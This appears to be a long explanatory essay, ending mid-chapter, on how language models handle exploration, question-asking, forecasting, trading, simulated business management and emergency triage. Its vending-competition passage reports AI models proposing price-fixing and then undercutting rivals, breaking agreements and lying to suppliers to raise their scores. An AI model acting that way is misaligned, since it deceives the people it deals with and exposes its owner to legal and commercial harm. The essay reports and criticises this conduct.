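Sometimes the only way to learn about an option is to choose it. Researchers study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In a two-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between two machines and sees only the payoff of the chosen one. Each time, the player can exploit by choosing the machine that looks better so far, or explore by choosing the other one to learn about it.

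Suppose machine A pays $1 half the time. Machine B is equally likely to be a good machine, which pays $1 on 80% of plays, or a bad one, which pays $1 on 10%. B's overall chance of paying is 0.45, so a player with one play left should choose A. With two plays left, the player should try B first. If B pays, it is probably the good machine, and its chance of paying again rises to 0.72. If it doesn't, the player can switch to A. The second play is then worth 0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.5 = $0.60 on average, so the two plays are worth $1.05, compared with $1.00 for playing A twice. With ten plays left, trying B once and staying with whichever machine then has the better odds is worth $5.85, compared with $5.00 for always playing A.

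A player who only exploits never tries B and never discovers the mistake, because playing A gives no information about B. The usual measure of such losses is regret, the gap between what the player earned and what they would have earned from the best option.

### Bandit experiments from 2024 to 2026

Early language models often settled on an option too soon. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on choosing between buttons. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 tried the best button only a few times and then abandoned it. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a running average for each button, and room to reason. GPT-4 failed when the averages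 were removed from that prompt.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random exploration, which is unpredictability in a player's choices, from directed exploration, which favours the options the player knows least about. With two options and fixed average payoffs, models that reasoned matched people on both. A harder task had four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, so players needed to recheck options that once looked poor. The models' directed exploration was less effective in this task, and people had the lowest regret.

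The results from 2026 are mixed. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple programs that explore first and then exploit what they found consistently beat language models. In one task, after finding a first peak in a hidden landscape, a small model often spent most of its remaining tries nearby. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 found the better of two options and, with little randomness in their answers, chose it at least 95% of the time. When both options were equally good, people split their choices evenly but the models did not. An uneven split doesn't reduce the total reward as long as the rewards for each option stay the same, but it could make a model slow to notice a change.

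The names of the options can also stop a model from exploring. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, and scaled regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the options were farm fields with meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both scored 0.15, the same as a standard algorithm. When the worst field was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to 0.71, but Gemini's rose only to 0.17. Misleading names affected Gemini more in a clothing task, where its regret reached 0.56.

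Starting with an option called "Highest" is sensible, because a name is evidence. But the payoffs in these runs had no randomness, so trying each option once would have revealed the best. The models explored much more when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payoff, which made every payoff negative but didn't change which option was best. The models seem to have treated any gain as good enough, like Simon's house seller. All these bandit experiments used small or older models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may explore better.

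### Three classic tests of learning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave three psychological tests to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and to 360 people, 120 for each test.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, which tests learning under uncertainty, players draw from four decks of cards over 80 rounds. Two decks pay more up front, but their penalties make them worse in the long run. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did, and all except GPT-4o came close to standard bandit algorithms. This task is easier than finding the one good button among five, because two of the four decks are good and a player who settles on either one early does well.

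The Cambridge Gambling Task tests decisions under known risk. Players see ten red and blue boxes, guess whether a red or a blue box hides a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their score. The models almost always picked the more common colour, while people sometimes didn't. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude outscored people, GPT-4o did about as well, and Gemini did worse.

People varied their bets with the odds much more than the models did. They bet about 25% of their score when the boxes were split 6 to 4, and more when the split was more uneven. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, the two highest-scoring models, bet about 90% whatever the odds. Li and colleagues call it optimal to bet 95% every time, which is true for someone who cares only about the average score. But losing two bets of 95% leaves a player with 0.25% of their score, and with a 6-to-4 split the chance of losing both is 16%. A player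 with logarithmic utility should bet 20% at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1, which is closer to what people did, and by that standard both models bet too much.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The rule changes without warning after eight correct answers in a row. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human participants, and every other model beat them.

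Li and colleagues then fitted learning models to the choices. In the card-deck task, the language models relied more on accumulated past results than people did and chose the deck with the best record more consistently. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, while each language model preferred one of them. In the sorting task, most of the language models' errors came from applying the old rule after it had changed, but most of people's errors did not.

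Part of this difference may arise because the prompt listed all the model's earlier choices and results in every round, while people had to remember theirs. Even a perfect player will usually apply the old rule once after each change, because an error is the only sign that the rule has changed. A player who makes few other mistakes will therefore seem to cling to old rules.

### Collecting evidence and drawing conclusions

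A bandit score depends on both choosing what to observe and learning from it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates these abilities. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and each of the others does so half the time. A player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, then names the unusual one. Presses earn no reward, so the only reason to press a button is to gather evidence.

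The best strategy is to always press the button that is currently most likely to be the unusual one. If button A lights up red on the first press, the probability that it is the unusual one rises from 25% to 37.5%. If it lights up green on the next press, the probability falls to about 11%, so a wrong guess usually doesn't last long.

A perfect player wins 67.8% of these games. To find out where others lose, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence they had collected:

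| Player | Lost through poor choice of evidence | Lost through poor conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning cut the models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 points but their losses from poor evidence by only 3.0 points. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gap, since gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning when choosing a button to press than when giving its final answer.

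These results help explain why a model that handles described gambles well may still do badly when it has to explore. A described gamble gives the model all the numbers it needs. When the model explores, the numbers it has depend on its earlier choices, and even a perfect calculation can't make up for evidence it never collected. It also has to decide when to stop exploring.

### Questions in a game of Battleship

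Asking a good question is harder than choosing one of four buttons, because the player has to invent the question. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) adapted Battleship to study this. A "Captain" tries to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 board with at most 40 shots, and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who can see the ships. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had models play as Captain on the same boards.

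The researchers measured each question by its expected information gain. If the answer would be "yes" on half of the remaining possible boards, a reliable answer halves the possibilities, which is a gain of one bit. If the answer would be the same on every possible board, the gain is zero. They assumed that one answer in ten is wrong, which lowers the maximum gain to 0.53 bits. They also scored each Captain's targeting from 0 to 1, and this score is high only if most shots hit and the Captain finds most of the ships.

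GPT-5 had a targeting score of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for the small model Llama 4 Scout. The two weaker models used nearly all their questions, often at the start, and 15% to 19% of these questions could not have given them new information. People and GPT-5 asked roughly eight questions per game, rarely asked redundant ones, and saved some for later.

The researchers then added a program that keeps a sample of the boards that fit the answers so far. It helps the Captain in three ways:

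- The model proposes up to ten questions, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
- The program shoots at the square that is most likely to contain a ship.
- It asks a question only if 95% of the expected chance of a hit after the answer is higher than the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 50% chance and a question would raise this to 60% on average, it asks, because 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

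With all three, Llama's targeting score rose to 0.76, and its win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. It beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of the cost. Better questions alone raised the weaker models' scores by less than 0.03, because they couldn't turn the answers into good shots. GPT-5 gained little from better questions or better shots, perhaps because it already used similar methods. In the game Guess Who?, help with questions and moves raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90%.

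### What short games leave out

The program works because it can generate possible boards and check every question against them. Bandits and Battleship are small worlds in Savage's sense, so they can't test whether a model thinks of a possibility that nobody has listed. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested agents on the more open task of finding an item that someone mentioned in a conversation. Between 70% and 92% of the stronger agents' failures happened before they came across the right item. Once they came across it, they chose it about nine times out of ten.

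Exploration in these games is also harmless. A doctor who tries a drug to learn about it puts a patient at risk, and someone who buys the wrong house can't easily try another. The games give feedback immediately, while a business may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Even Battleship has no penalty for asking questions up to the limit, since wins depend on the number of shots. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model knows when a question is worth a busy person's time.

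### Finding the fact that matters

Some newer tests leave a necessary fact out of a request and check whether the model asks for it. QuestBench, for example, uses logic and mathematics problems with one missing variable. Models easily find such gaps when they are obvious. In the block-building tasks of *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), instructions sometimes left out the colour or number of the blocks, and 164 of the models' 168 questions were about the missing detail.

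In ordinary conversation, models often don't ask for clarification when they should. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that two human judges would have asked for it on at least 96% of a sample of vague requests, while Qwen3.5-27B, without a special prompt, asked on about 2%. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they rarely respond to one by asking what the user meant. Giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask.

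The second difficulty is choosing what to ask about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. A simulated staff member knew several facts missing from the records, for example that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others sound just as important but make no difference, such as a similar deadline for a vehicle that would be back in time anyway.

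To value each fact, the researchers took the safest plan for someone who doesn't know whether the fact holds and calculated the most that plan could fall short of the best one. In a task about blending sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but knowing about it has zero value because the best blend stays the same. A change in the price of maltose alters the best blend, so a planner should ask about it.

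| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Important facts learned | Unimportant look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions, but it learned facts that only resembled the important ones as often as it learned the important ones. It had a program for solving planning problems, so it could have checked which possible changes would affect its plan before asking.

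The test was harder than real life in one way: the simulated staff answered only questions about specific things, so a model could not ask whether there was anything else it should know. Simulated people can also be too helpful. When a plan was wrong, human participants left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulation to match the human replies.

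### Knowing when to stop

Each search or question takes time or money, so a model also has to judge when it has enough evidence. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests this with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. A player can check boxes before choosing one, but each check shrinks the prize by a fixed percentage. The best rule is to choose a box once the probability that it holds the prize exceeds the fraction of the prize that would remain after another check. Until then, the player should check the box most likely to hold the prize.

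Suppose the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%. Choosing the first box immediately yields 0.70 of the prize on average. If each check reduces the prize by 10%, checking first yields 0.87 on average, so the player should check. If each check reduces it by 40%, checking first yields only 0.54.

The small model Qwen3-8B followed the best rule in 94% of games when it was given the probabilities and could reason. It did so in only 20% when it had the probabilities but could not reason, and in 23% when it could reason but didn't have the probabilities, though nobody could apply the rule reliably without them. In a more realistic task, the model had to decide whether to look something up before answering a question. The penalty for searching had only a weak effect on its decisions. Ding and colleagues found that it tended to answer if it could produce a plausible answer and to search otherwise.

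Other agents search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that small models kept querying a failing source after judging its results useless. Telling them the cost of a query or giving them a stopping rule was not enough to make them stop at the right time.

Newer models can make the opposite mistake and stop too early. *SpatialWorld* (2026) compared GPT-5 with the later GPT-5.4 on 609 tasks in simulated homes and streets. GPT-5 completed 78 of them and GPT-5.4 only 40. Among the GPT-5.4 failures whose records allowed a comparison, the model declared the task finished too early in 32% and gave up in another 49%. GPT-5.4 took about half as many steps as GPT-5, both when it succeeded and when it failed.

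## Forecasts and simulated businesses scored by their outcomes

When a model forecasts an election or runs a shop, researchers have to wait for the result to score it. They can't just compare its answers with one another, as they do in a consistency test. The result may depend partly on luck, and it shows nothing if the model already had the answer.

### How many bets it takes to see skill

Suppose one forecaster picks the winning side of even-money bets 55% of the time, while another picks sides by tossing a coin. Over 100 bets, the coin tosser wins 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A record of 55 wins is weak evidence of skill, because the coin tosser has an 18% chance of doing at least that well.

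For a better test, we can set a pass mark that the coin tosser reaches only 5% of the time, and use enough bets for the skilled forecaster to reach it 80% of the time. With n bets, each forecaster's wins have a standard deviation of about 0.5√n. The pass mark must be 1.645 standard deviations above the coin tosser's average and 0.84 below the skilled forecaster's. Their averages differ by 0.05n, so

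0.05n = (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.5√n,

which gives n ≈ 620. At one bet a week, the test would take 12 years.

The calculation assumes that the bets are independent. A hundred bets on technology shares on the same day mostly win or lose together, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred independent bets. Also, if a hundred people choose their bets by tossing a coin, about five will pass the test.

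Probabilities contain more information than wins and losses, but luck still affects how forecasters rank. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with noisy probabilities beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

### Answers the model already knows

A model may remember events from before its training data ends. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

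Answers can also leak when a test treats news as known before it was published. Wang tested a rule that buys a company's shares after good news and bets against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test assumed that each headline was known by the close of trading on its date, but many headlines came out after the close. When the rule could act only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

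The safest approach is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The company FutureSearch instead tests its systems on 2,386 past questions with a frozen copy of the web. This keeps the answers out of search results, but they may still be in a model's training data. Its best system has a Brier score of 0.112 on the 2,015 yes-or-no questions, with an interval from 0.103 to 0.120, so even a test of this size leaves some doubt about a forecaster's accuracy.

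### Models against expert forecasters

ForecastBench is a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions, such as whether a share price will rise, come from databases. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where the price of a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability.

In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 on the Brier score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that models would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were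 entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The top system, built by Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

This result doesn't establish that the models and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the models answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also points out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that frequent new AI entries make it more likely that one will rank first by luck. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April.

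On questions from markets, forecasters also see the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what someone would score by submitting that price unchanged. The benchmark's index is (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the Brier score adjusted for difficulty, so higher is better:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
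| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own runs, which lack the extra tools of the leading entries, would have done better by copying the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis, so their results are less likely to be luck. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved, so the one-point difference between them and Cassi's system means little.

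The market price also makes calibration harder to interpret. Bastani and colleagues report that Cassi leaves its models' probabilities uncorrected because it finds them broadly well calibrated already. But any forecaster that stays close to a calibrated market price will be calibrated too, regardless of what it knows about the event. It also can't profit by betting at that price, because it never disagrees with the price.

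Metaculus compares models and experts on the same questions. It combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one and those of the ten best AI systems, or bots, into another. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so that a lucky streak doesn't carry over into the comparison. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened, divided by the professionals' probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages:

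| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. Luck could easily explain the summer gap (p = 0.935), but either side could still have a small advantage. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

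These results come from the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Most leading bots add software to a model to search for evidence and combine several forecasts. Without such software, models were still approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of Metaculus's ordinary users in May 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Someone who just asks a chatbot for a probability may therefore get a less accurate forecast than the benchmark records suggest.

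AI systems also do well in contests open to the public. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, before the summer Metaculus Cup had finished, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests.

### Trading trials

A trading account can show a profit or loss within days, but a single account is weak evidence of skill. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost money, with losses between 16.0% and 30.8%. Their ranking is less informative than the fact that they all lost, because each model had only one account and the leader after 34 days finished second.

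Wang ran a much larger trial, with 91 simulated runs of six small and mid-sized models. The models traded 56 large US companies during a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. In most runs, Wang hid the dates and company names to make it harder for the models to rely on memory. Two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period differed by only 8.7 points.

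A profit can come from the market rather than from the choice of shares. An agent with half its money in shares gains about 5% when the market rises by 10%, whichever typical shares it owns. Wang therefore estimated how much of each return came from the market and from broad styles, such as owning fast-growing companies. The remainder, called alpha, measures skill at choosing shares.

No run had a significant alpha, but each lasted only about a year, so an alpha below roughly 14% a year would not have stood out from chance. The average across all runs, which is a stronger test, was −2.3% a year (interval −4.7% to 0.1%), so the models' stock picks added nothing and may have cost them money.

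The individual trades gave the same result. Among 9,101 purchases and sales, half turned out better than the market over the next five trading days. The models' choices were about as good as random choices of shares from the same industries. The models more often chose companies with favourable news, but two of them did equally well when Wang removed the news or attached it to the wrong companies.

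The models also timed the 2020 crash badly. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple rule that follows price trends gained 67.4% that year, more than any model. But it did worse than several of the models in 2022, so its record doesn't prove skill either.

Models did follow a trading rule reliably. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points on average. A model might therefore be useful for carrying out a user's sound strategy, even if it couldn't have devised that strategy itself.

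Other large trials also found no skill at picking investments. Wang's *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested five models before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 price drops that followed bad news. None beat simple bets such as buying before every announcement, and the only gains came from events the models had memorized in training. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which one model traded users' real money, and it also reports no sign that the model could predict prices. That evidence is weaker than the number of accounts suggests, because all of them traded the same 12 cryptocurrency tokens during the same 21 days.

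These failures are consistent with the forecasting results, because a forecaster can be about as accurate as an expert and still not make money. To make money, it has to be more accurate than the market price by enough to cover trading costs. Wang didn't test the largest models, so the trial can't show whether they would do better.

### Running a shop

Running a business requires many decisions that depend on earlier ones. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, built by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates prices, orders stock and handles refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries never arrive. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of fees. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

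The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, and notes that even top models earn only a small fraction of this. Averaging five runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. If single runs had a standard deviation of $2,000, the average of five would have a standard deviation of about $900, so a $1,000 gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

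Real shops have been harder for models than simulated ones. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude set prices, managed stock and took orders for a small shop in a San Francisco office. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. In a related experiment at a newspaper's offices, one AI agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Each shop was a single trial, so these results don't show how often such failures happen.

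The models of 2026 manage the simulation much better. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In July, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a version where they ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the $63,000 estimate, because competitors drive down prices. It also doesn't mean that the model could run an office shop, because simulated sales depend on things like the price, the weather and the day of the week, while customers in a shop may talk the model into bad deals.

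### Good forecasts, poor actions and dubious profits

The forecasting results fit the laboratory finding that reasoning models do well when a question contains the facts they need. In a forecasting system, human-designed software does much of the searching, and the model answers one well-defined question. Running a simulated shop is more like the exploration games, where a model's earlier choices determine what it learns and what it can do next.

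Even a small error rate matters over a long series of decisions. An agent that gets each decision right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without a mistake. It can recover from paying too much for one delivery, but perhaps not from spending its last $500 on stock it can't sell.

A forecaster can also be right most of the time and still lose money. A trader whose forecasts are right on 60% of days loses an average of 20 cents a day if it gains $1 each time it is right and loses $2 each time it is wrong. In *The Losing Winner*, training made a small model better at predicting the next day's Bitcoin market but didn't make its trading profitable. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster the same and changed the rules for choosing bets, setting their size and limiting risk. Better rules improved the results, though the sample was small.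 These results, like the experiments in which models bet against their own stated probabilities, suggest that people should test forecasts and actions separately.

A model can also make a profit through conduct that a business owner would not accept. In the vending competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. These tactics may have been rational for an agent that values only its final balance, but a real owner could face lawsuits, fines for price-fixing and suppliers who refuse to sell to the shop again. Unless the score includes these consequences, a model can earn more in the simulation by making decisions that would leave a real owner worse off.

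## A deployed assistant: emergency triage by ChatGPT Health

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Sending someone to an emergency department unnecessarily wastes their time and money, but it is a much worse error to tell someone with an emergency to wait, which can kill them.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant that could draw on a user's medical records. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but physicians had helped shape how urgently it encouraged people to see a clinician. OpenAI didn't state how many unnecessary visits it would accept to avoid one missed emergency.

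### Sixty written cases

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product on short written cases, called vignettes, starting two days after its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians independently judged the urgency of each of the 60 vignettes, and accepted two neighbouring answers for borderline cases.

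Each vignette had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had understated or exaggerated the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health was prompted to give one of four urgency levels, an explanation and a confidence rating, and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

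For the 480 responses to vignettes with a single correct answer, the results were:

| Correct advice | Responses | Product gave this advice |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The product under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergencies, recommending in each case that the patient see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It also recommended too much care for most patients who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

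Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. Other details changed the product's responses when they shouldn't have. In one scenario about a patient with suicidal thoughts, it showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the case included no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results, although the danger was the same.

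### Two illnesses behind the headline

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes about two illnesses: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The product under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, it under-triaged none of 128 responses. Including these lowers the overall rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often the product under-triages emergencies in general.

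The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times without relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health noted an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, then added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure".

### Does the answer format explain the result?

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026) reports the company's explanation that in real conversations, users and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions that can change the assessment.

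Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the format matters. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency vignettes, the rate of under-triage was:

| Question | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | one of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
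| Original wording, without the answer rules | free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | one of four letters | 21% |

The models scored worse on these cases when they answered in free text. But every miss was just one level below an emergency, and many answers set a condition, such as being seen today and going to the emergency department if a ketone test was high. Two language models had to reduce this advice to a single letter. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues constructed themselves, free text had the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they answered freely.

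These results show that the measured rate depends heavily on the format. They don't show that ChatGPT Health would have done better in a conversation, because the researchers could not test the product and never let a patient answer a model's question. A physician who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately. If that physician is right, most of the product's 33 misses were defensible advice.

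### Ranking patients well

A triage product can miss an emergency because it fails to recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger but requires too much certainty before acting. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They excluded the 384 responses to vignettes where the physicians accepted either an emergency visit or a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours. Of the remaining 576 responses, 64 involved emergencies and 512 did not. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department.

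The researchers then asked several models, including GPT-5-mini, on which the product reportedly ran, how likely each patient was to need emergency care. They measured how well each model's answers separated emergencies from non-emergencies using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of emergencies caught against the share of non-emergencies wrongly flagged at every decision threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

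The models' AUROCs were between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC measures only how well the probabilities rank emergencies above other cases, not whether they are calibrated or how a model acts on them. A model that gave every emergency a probability of 0.3 and every other patient 0.1 would have an AUROC of 1, but it would miss every emergency if it acted only on probabilities above 0.5.

These high scores are partly due to easy comparisons. Only 160 of the 512 non-emergencies were clearly urgent cases that needed a doctor within 24–48 hours. When comparing an emergency with one of these cases, a model could rank them the wrong way round 16% of the time and still have an AUROC of 0.95, as long as it ranked every other pair correctly. When Yamin and colleagues used a larger set of 1,248 cases and counted the borderline ones as emergencies, the scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

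### From decisions to a cost ratio

To find out how a model weighs the two errors, the researchers asked for its decision on each case in a separate session, as a yes or no. They then fitted a logistic curve to the chance that the model refers a patient for whom it stated the probability p:

chance of referral = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp)).

The model's decision threshold is p = −a / b, the point at which it refers half of its patients. For example, if the best fit has a = −2 and b = 10, the threshold is 0.2, which implies a cost ratio of 4.

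The same rule turns a desired ratio into a threshold. A ratio of 5 gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 5) = 0.167, and a ratio of 10 gives 1 / (1 + 10) = 0.091. Suppose a patient has a 0.12 probability of needing emergency care. With a ratio of 10, the expected loss is 1.2 for waiting and 0.88 for referral, so the patient should go. With a ratio of 5, the expected loss for waiting falls to 0.6, which is less than the 0.88 for referral, so waiting is the better choice.

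Whether one assistant triages better than another also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With no stated priority, the models from other families caught 94–100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%. The least favourable combination of these figures, 94% and 28%, would give about 4 misses and 143 false alarms. ChatGPT Health had 33 misses and about 51 false alarms. If both errors are equally bad, ChatGPT Health does better, with 84 errors against 147. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, it does worse, with a weighted total of 216 against 163. The two are equal when a miss is about 3.2 times as bad.

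### Priorities that nobody chose

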